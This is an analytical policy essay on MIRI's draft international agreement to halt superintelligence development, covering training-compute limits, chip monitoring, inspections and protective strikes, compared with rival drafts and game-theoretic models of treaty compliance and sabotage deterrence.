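Both bills would commit a government to seeking an international agreement, but neither includes a draft of one. Several groups have written drafts. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. A shorter conference version, published in July 2026, has the same training limits. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses.

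The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which resembles one of the two parts of the American bill's definition. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so in practice the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

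### A coalition led by the United States and China

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They conclude that the agreement must eventually cover every country but cannot start without these two. Other states would join for security and access to AI chips, or because of sanctions.

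A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could act only by consensus, so either of the two governments could veto any of its decisions.

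Taiwan is an awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Limits on training

The agreement sets three limits, all measured in FLOP:

- above 10^24, nobody may train a new model;
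- above 10^23, nobody may give an existing model further training;
- above 10^22, developers need permission to train at all.

By the formula given earlier, a model with 20 billion parameters reaches the 10^24 ceiling after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the American pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times as much training compute as the ceiling allows. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

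By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using them, because many are free to download and no authority could recall every copy. The agreement counts any new training of these models as "post-training", so the 10^23 limit applies, which would let a company update an old model but not turn it into a much stronger one.

Before starting a training run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to report its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could examine the unfinished model and order a halt. These rules would apply in every member country, so a university in Brazil that wanted to train a modest model for a few weeks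 would need written approval from both inspectors.

The technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above the ceiling. Either government could veto these exceptions too.

### How a limit on chips supports a limit on training

Outsiders cannot directly observe how much computation went into a model, so the agreement also controls chips. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s counts as a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same place, have fast connections or work together over a network. These clusters would have to be in declared, continuously monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares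 the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

Suppose someone keeps exactly 16 H100s in a basement, which the agreement allows. At the speed assumed earlier, 40 per cent of the H100's peak, together they perform:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

Dividing the two main limits by this speed gives the time needed to reach each:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

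10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

The owner could secretly carry out a run that required permission, but would need five years to complete one that was banned outright. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for the first and two years for the second, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a more compact number format that doubles the chips' speed. Developers already train large models in that format, so two years is the safer figure for planning.

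That margin would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, matching a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 1/81 as many. The basement chips in the first calculation could perform them in about 22 days. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers.

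A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of 10^24 operations in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be watching before the run began. But passing the ceiling would not in itself produce superintelligence. If that took 10^27 operations, the same data centre would need almost four months, which would give other states some time to react.

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

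The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. In a timetable in an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow up to two years to track down clusters of 16 to 100 chips. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

The coalition would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making them. The council could limit how many AI chips the world produced each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to leave the agreement and race ahead.

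### Restrictions on research

The agreement restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. This includes:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods of training across scattered computers, outside the monitored facilities;
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

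The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

It is unclear how much research the article would prohibit. Its text covers only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computation required, but Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that the prohibition must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Finding a slightly faster way to multiply matrices would be allowed under the text but perhaps not under the commentary. The technical body could clarify the boundary, including at researchers' request, but no court would review its answer.

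Enforcement would depend on monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. A large intelligence service could monitor 5,000 people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

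### Inspections, sanctions and force

Monitoring inside declared facilities could combine resident inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. If these methods could not show that the chips were doing only permitted work, the facility would have to switch them off.

Inspectors would have a much easier job if they only had to detect training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so their claim is less certain now. If existing models could do substantial AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people were using them for.

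To find undeclared sites, the agreement relies on national intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the inspected country must approve the inspectors, and the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. Even so, challenge inspections, the agreement's strongest means of inspection, would be least dependable in the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

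A country found in breach could face extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up chips. From the start, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell those countries any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That would include the processors in modern phones, so a country that stayed out could have trouble importing ordinary electronics.

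Article XII would authorise "protective actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, who is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could act alone, without the council's prior approval, if it had credible evidence and its response was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and take no territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

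The council would review each action afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, it could not condemn a strike by the United States or China without that country's agreement. The limits on force would therefore constrain smaller members much more than these two countries, which are the most likely to use force.

### Amending, leaving and ending the agreement

The United States and China could amend any article by agreeing between themselves, and the amendment would bind every member. Other countries could make recommendations, attend a review conference every three years, or withdraw from the treaty.

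A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would then be subject to protective actions like any other outsider. These terms might deter a medium-sized country, but nobody could easily impose them on the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each of the two powers permanently shut off the other's chips. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer still, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this because people would lose the AI services they already use.

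The agreement has no end date, and its articles do not state when the ban should be lifted. The accompanying paper suggests some conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of success in giving AI safe goals, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Either leading power could block a relaxation indefinitely, even if the scientific conditions had been met.

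Scher and colleagues argue that a short agreement might expire before the safety research is finished, while a long one can end early. Some researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do that research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that systems that are good enough might not be safe to rely on.

The proposals outline a gradual path to these requirements. Governments would first jointly promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication lines and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then accept binding limits.

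### Other drafts and proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a global ceiling of 10^24 operations before MIRI's agreement did. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time and later founded ControlAI, which wrote the British bill. His treaty is short and leaves most of the enforcement to an agency that states would negotiate afterwards. It is much stricter than MIRI's agreement in that it bans possessing and using systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them. OpenAI would have had to shut down GPT-4, and anyone with a copy of a large open model would have had to delete it.

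*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, comes with an online draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty shares the training limits and much of the wording of MIRI's agreement, but divides power more widely. A new international agency would answer to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority could order a challenge inspection. A developer could go ahead with training if the agency did not respond to its request within 30 days. Any member could block an amendment by voting against it. The restrictions on research are broader, however, and include any approach to AI other than machine learning.

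| | Miotti (2023) | If Anyone Builds It (2025) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Ban on possession and use | Use continues; further training limited to 10^23 FLOP | Use continues; further training limited to 10^23 FLOP |
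| Main decision-makers | Agency still to be negotiated | 15-state council, by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Non-parties | Members report suspected projects to the Security Council | Denial of chips; protective actions | Denial of chips; protective actions |
| Lifting the ban | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely | No condition in the articles | No condition in the articles; suggestions in the paper |

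The change from 15 states to two makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since neither could be outvoted. It also gives every other government less reason to see the agreement as legitimate.

Two other proposals are broader plans rather than treaty texts. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with three co-authors, would prevent superintelligence for a fixed period of 20 years, whereas the treaties either set conditions for lifting their restrictions or don't say when they would end. It combines national bans, including one on AI that improves AI, with new international institutions and a joint research laboratory. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. That was more than the estimated training computation of any model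 known when he wrote, so existing models could have stayed in use. Aguirre would also limit running systems to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the riskiest systems.

His higher ceiling would be much less burdensome than MIRI's and might be easier to negotiate. It is safe only if no system below 10^27 can become superintelligent or do the research that leads to superintelligence. Nobody can currently demonstrate that, and threefold annual progress in methods would undermine it within a few years unless the ceiling were lowered.

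### Benefits forgone

A ban on more capable general AI would delay any benefits it would bring, particularly in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead in AI. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, given the precautions governments take against much smaller risks, such as reactor accidents.

A rough calculation shows that the case for a ban depends heavily on that percentage. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the ban delayed it by 20 years, the delay would lead to 120 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 per cent chance to 80 million. A ban that removed the risk completely would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused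 if the chance were 10 per cent, but fewer if it were 1 per cent.

Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the ban, as would exceptions for medical AI, which would reduce the benefits lost. Doubts about whether the ban would work would weaken the case. The 10 per cent figure is contested. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of AI researchers, 38 per cent, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

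### Surveillance and concentrated power

The agreement would give governments a register of the world's large computing facilities, access to companies' training data and a reason to monitor scientists. An authoritarian government could use all three against its opponents. It could also use a ban on "restricted research" to silence an inconvenient academic.

Scher and colleagues admit the danger but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect that a private company would then build superintelligence and between one and ten people would control it. They would limit abuse by giving the authorities narrow powers, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

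Their comparison applies only if the people who build superintelligence can control it, whereas the main argument for the agreement is that they cannot. The two arguments are compatible, since both outcomes would be terrible, but for someone who expects neither, the surveillance has no compensating benefit. The safeguards are also weak, because only two governments share control, one of which runs a one-party state, and together they could decide what AI everyone else may train. The earlier draft would reduce that danger with an elected council, but it would monitor researchers more intrusively, tracking their whereabouts as well as their jobs.

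### Force against states that never agreed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only states that have consented to it. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot remove an outsider's right to defend itself. The agreement bases protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, so Scher and colleagues have to argue that the speed and scale of the threat justify acting first.

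A government could bomb an ordinary data centre because of faulty intelligence, or use superintelligence as a pretext for an attack. A strike meant to prevent extinction could also start a nuclear war if the target responded with nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues answer that governments that understood the threat would be willing to use force whatever the terms of a treaty. Some strategists likewise expect rivals to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. If so, everyone at least knows from written rules what will provoke an attack and what will end it. This is a reasonable defence of having rules about force, but it does not justify letting a single state decide that the evidence is good enough. Requiring prior approval, except in emergencies, would be an obvious improvement, although a veto could then protect a project run by one of the council's own members.

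### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", and argue that governments should instead work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on AI must become steadily more intrusive to keep working, because many people know how to build advanced models and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Restrictions also leave a few developers in charge of the technology, they argue, so a single failure or leak can do more damage, and a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared when it spreads. They would put most defences where attacks occur rather than in the models. A model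 asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud. Governments can also protect networks and improve defences against pandemics whether or not an attacker uses AI.

MIRI accepts much of the first step. Its agreement restricts research as well as chips because training costs fall by a factor of three each year. Narayanan and Kapoor would see those restrictions as evidence that nonproliferation keeps expanding, while Scher and colleagues accept them as necessary for nonproliferation to work.

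Scher and colleagues reply that resilience may fail against technologies that favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before defenders have repaired every important system. Resilience also depends on people surviving the first disaster, so it would not help if a superintelligence killed everyone.

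Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that last premise. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they think people can keep control of it with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. If they are right, the treaty would require countries to give up a great deal to prevent something unlikely. Otherwise, resilience would help against many smaller dangers but not the one the treaty is meant to prevent.

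Governments can strengthen networks and hospitals without settling this dispute, and none of the drafts would stop them. The conflict over open models and AI research is harder to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have access to both, while MIRI wants to restrict them.

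## Formal models: when states would keep such an agreement

No higher authority can force the United States and China to keep a treaty on superintelligence, so each would comply only as long as it preferred complying to cheating. Game theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly through the prisoner's dilemma. Their models show what a lasting agreement depends on, though they cannot predict what a particular government will do.

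### The prisoner's dilemma and slow detection

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence or hold back. A state's payoff depends on what both do:

- T (temptation), if it builds while the other holds back;
- R (mutual restraint), if both hold back;
- P (mutual defection), if both build;
- S (lone restraint), if it holds back while the other builds.

The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S, where T is a state's payoff if it alone builds, R if neither builds, P if both build, and S if only the other builds. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the states choose only once, each does better by building whatever the other does, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if the other refrains and 1 rather than 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built.

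If the choice recurs, each state can hold back until it catches the other cheating, then build in every period afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. Permanent restraint is then worth R/(1 − δ). A state that starts to cheat gets T for the k periods before the other finds out, and P from then on:

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ)

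Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P, which rearranges to:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Governments have to be more patient when detection is slower: δ must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.93 if it takes ten.

The agreement is also harder to sustain when the payoff from cheating, T, is larger. With T at 5, a government with a δ of 0.95 would hold back even if detection took 13 periods. With T at 20, it would hold back only if detection took at most two periods, and with T at 50, it would cheat even if detection took only one.

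### A lasting prize and a shared danger

That calculation assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat. If the first state to build superintelligence gains lasting dominance, it can't be punished later, and only the chance of being stopped in time can deter cheating. Suppose a secret project succeeds with probability q and brings 5 in every period afterwards, while failure brings 1. Cheating beats restraint, which brings 3, if 5q + (1 − q) > 3, or q is above 50 per cent. If dominance is worth 21 per period, any chance of success above 10 per cent is enough.

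The danger of extinction works in the opposite direction. Suppose that building superintelligence leads, with probability p, to a catastrophe that gives everyone a payoff of −100. A state that builds alone can now expect:

5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p

This falls below 3 once p exceeds about 2 per cent. The state then prefers to hold back even without a threat of punishment, provided the other state does too.

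If the rival is building anyway and a second project adds no risk, the state faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it builds. Building gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if it survives, so it builds. Mutual restraint and a race are now both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Governments in it don't want to cheat, but they need to know that the other side is holding back, which inspectors could confirm.

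The 2 per cent figure depends on the payoffs. A leader who valued sole possession of superintelligence at 50 would build it at any risk below 31 per cent. Leaders would also be acting on the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this point in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book. They think people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Some state might be reckless enough to take those odds, though in the model above it would have to value success at more than 8.4. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the real danger is far greater, and that leaders who understood it would sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives.

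This argument is logically sound, but it depends on persuading leaders. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests a high T and a low p. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a coalition of frightened powers could deter a leader who disagreed. A leader who puts p at 0.5 per cent values building at about 4.5. A 20 per cent chance of the coalition inflicting a loss of 10 would reduce that to about 2.5, making restraint the better choice. Such deterrence might work against a small country, but it is much less plausible if the leader governs the United States or China.

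A race can also raise p, because developers in a hurry take less care. Suppose a careful project has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a hasty one 10 per cent. Two equally careful or equally hasty rivals each have an even chance of finishing first, but a hasty one beats a careful one nine times in ten. Only the winner's project poses a danger. If winning is worth 40 and a catastrophe −100, the expected payoffs are:

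| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 18.8 | −5.1 |
| **State is hasty** | 23.3 | 8.0 |

Each state does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful or hasty. Both therefore hurry, which gives each a payoff of 8.0 instead of the 18.8 it would get if both were careful, and makes catastrophe ten times as likely. If winning is worth only 20, a state does better by being careful when its rival is careful (8.9 against 7.1), but still does better by hurrying when its rival hurries. An agreement on safety standards would then need only mutual assurance, whereas with the larger prize it would also need enforcement.

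### Why shallow treaties are easy to keep

States generally comply with the treaties they sign, and rarely because anyone threatens to punish them. Scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches result from vague wording or a lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, so they may comply without enforcement because the treaties they choose are easy to keep.

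They call the missing factor "depth", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a δ of 0.95. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

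Much of the arms control record fits this account. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, of 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Later treaties made real cuts without strong enforcement, which counts against the theory. Downs and colleagues accept these treaties as exceptions but doubt that the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that had driven the arms race was collapsing.

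Trade provides better evidence for this view. Under the old GATT agreement, either party to a dispute could veto retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

By this measure MIRI's proposed ceiling on training is extremely deep, since companies passed it years ago and would go far beyond it if nobody stopped them. Promises to give notice of large training runs would be shallow, so keeping them would be weak evidence that the same governments would keep a ban. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft resemble the veto that weakened GATT.

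Downs and colleagues admit that their argument fails if few regulatory problems resemble the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a treaty can be deep and still easy to keep, because a government that fears superintelligence gives up nothing it wants as long as its rival also holds back.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom let inspectors in. They point out that inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which seems an obvious reason for states to reject arms control.

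In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A secret effort to arm succeeds in any period with probability a, and the monitor detects an unsuccessful effort with probability d. Success also reveals the cheating. The surplus is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor can withdraw the other state's share of it as punishment. The state complies if:

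δ × [a + d(1 − a)] × surplus ≥ δ × a × gain from success − cost of the attempt

For illustration, let δ be 0.95, the surplus 10, the gain 50 and the cost 1. The monitor then needs a 33 per cent chance of detecting the effort in each period if a is 10 per cent, and an 87 per cent chance if a is 20 per cent. Better training methods would likewise raise the chance of detection needed to sustain a ban on superintelligence, since a secret project would need fewer chips and could finish sooner.

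Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat, provided that inspections are good enough and reveal nothing except whether a state is arming. The monitoring state would notice a breach at once and respond just as it would have done without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. This partly answers the problem of lasting dominance, because the agreement depends on early warning instead of later punishment. However, a country that had closed its laboratories under the treaty would need time to restart them, so it would respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

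Real inspections may show where a country is weak as well as whether it is complying, and the monitoring state may then do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

Iraq is their starkest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003.

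Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Britain between the world wars. The Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would expose how low its stocks had fallen. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them, though not measure them as well. Downs and colleagues are less impressed by those limits, citing historians who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and that the United States missed most of the violations. One of their examples, the battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, when the treaties no longer bound Japan.

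The same difference would matter for AI. A foreign government can probably find a very large data centre without help, but to verify a ban on large training runs it would also need to know what the chips inside are doing. An American inspector who reviewed code and data under MIRI's agreement might learn how a Chinese company trains its models, or what the Chinese army does with them. A Chinese inspector could learn as much in America, and either inspector could also learn where to strike the other country.

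Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the talks that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI, if it is technically possible to build one, would show that a training run had stayed below the limit without revealing the model or its training method.

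Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should make agreements easier, and AI fits them unevenly:

- **A neutral inspectorate.** It could report only whether a state was complying, but American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, and China would remember that.
- **Better remote sensing.** Satellites made the first SALT agreement possible. They can see buildings and cooling equipment but not a training run.
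- **Open societies.** Two countries with a free press should find it easier to monitor each other. Only one of the two leading AI powers has one.

Their three sets of cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters in practice. However, they judged its severity in each case themselves, from what officials wrote and said.

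### When civil and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They argue that nearly every technology is dual use, so two narrower properties matter more. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets each inspection exposes. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

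| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Agreements with various forms of monitoring | Long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a limited scope | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
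| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Almost no agreements | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites |

They call the last group the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they became more capable. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while the United States feared what inspections of its own satellites would reveal.

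Nuclear technology is the usual model for controls on AI, but the two differ in how much inspections would reveal. Although civil and military nuclear plants look alike, they contain few other secrets, so governments could tolerate inspectors. AI chips are in banks, hospitals, universities and intelligence agencies, where inspections could expose far more. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that international controls on AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

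That prediction is an extrapolation, because they excluded microprocessors and other components from their study on the grounds that these are not weapons in themselves. They expected most of the excluded technologies to fall in the dead zone, but also thought that states had little to gain from limiting them. People who fear extinction would say that states have much to gain from limiting large stocks of AI chips. Five cases are also too few to show that agreement is impossible.

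A more basic difficulty with applying their conclusion to the draft treaties is that Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with distinguishing military AI from civilian AI, whereas MIRI's agreement would ban all training runs above its ceiling, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s had a similar option. They could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to distinguish civilian lorries from army transports. Coe and Vaynman note that such a ban is viable only if its cost to the civilian economy is not too high, and that their model leaves this cost out.

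A blanket ban therefore makes cheating easier to recognise, but states give up more by keeping the treaty. Inspectors would still have to tell a forbidden training run from the lawful running of existing models on the same chips, in buildings that hold other people's confidential information. MIRI proposes gathering the chips into declared facilities, which would separate AI from other activities and so make it more like nuclear technology. The proposal's exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles would bring back some of the need to judge what a system is for.

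Vaynman and Volpe propose that states restrict behaviour rather than capabilities, for instance by agreeing not to use AI in certain attacks. They accept that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it is useless against a technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone.

Both governments must want an agreement, even if it can be verified. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that political willingness comes before questions of enforcement. Two governments that would both gain from a deal may still fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms. For example, the United States might want to freeze AI development while American companies lead, and China might refuse until it has caught up.

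### Enforcement by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of restraint that requires no treaty. They argue that a superpower has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that other states will disable such a project before it succeeds and that, knowing this, no state will start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

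The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, adds the corruption of a rival's models and attacks on chip supply chains. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. None of them involved two nuclear powers of similar strength at peace with each other.

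Sabotage reduces the expected value of cheating. Suppose superintelligence is worth 21 to the state that builds it alone, a rival stops the project with probability s, and a sabotaged builder loses 5. The builder's expected payoff is then 21(1 − s) − 5s, which is less than the 3 it would get from restraint if s is above 69 per cent. If superintelligence is worth 50, s must exceed 85 per cent for restraint to be the better choice. In the ordinary repeated game, the threat of punishment is empty if cheating brings lasting dominance, because the punishment would come after the builder had succeeded. Sabotage avoids this problem because it comes before.

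All this depends on good information and reliable means of attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption, that AI development passes through some stage that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. If only the United States had these abilities, only China would be deterred. The threat must also be believable, since a government will bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country only if it fears the AI project more than the war that might follow.

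*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but doubts it would last. AI may improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage stops working. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

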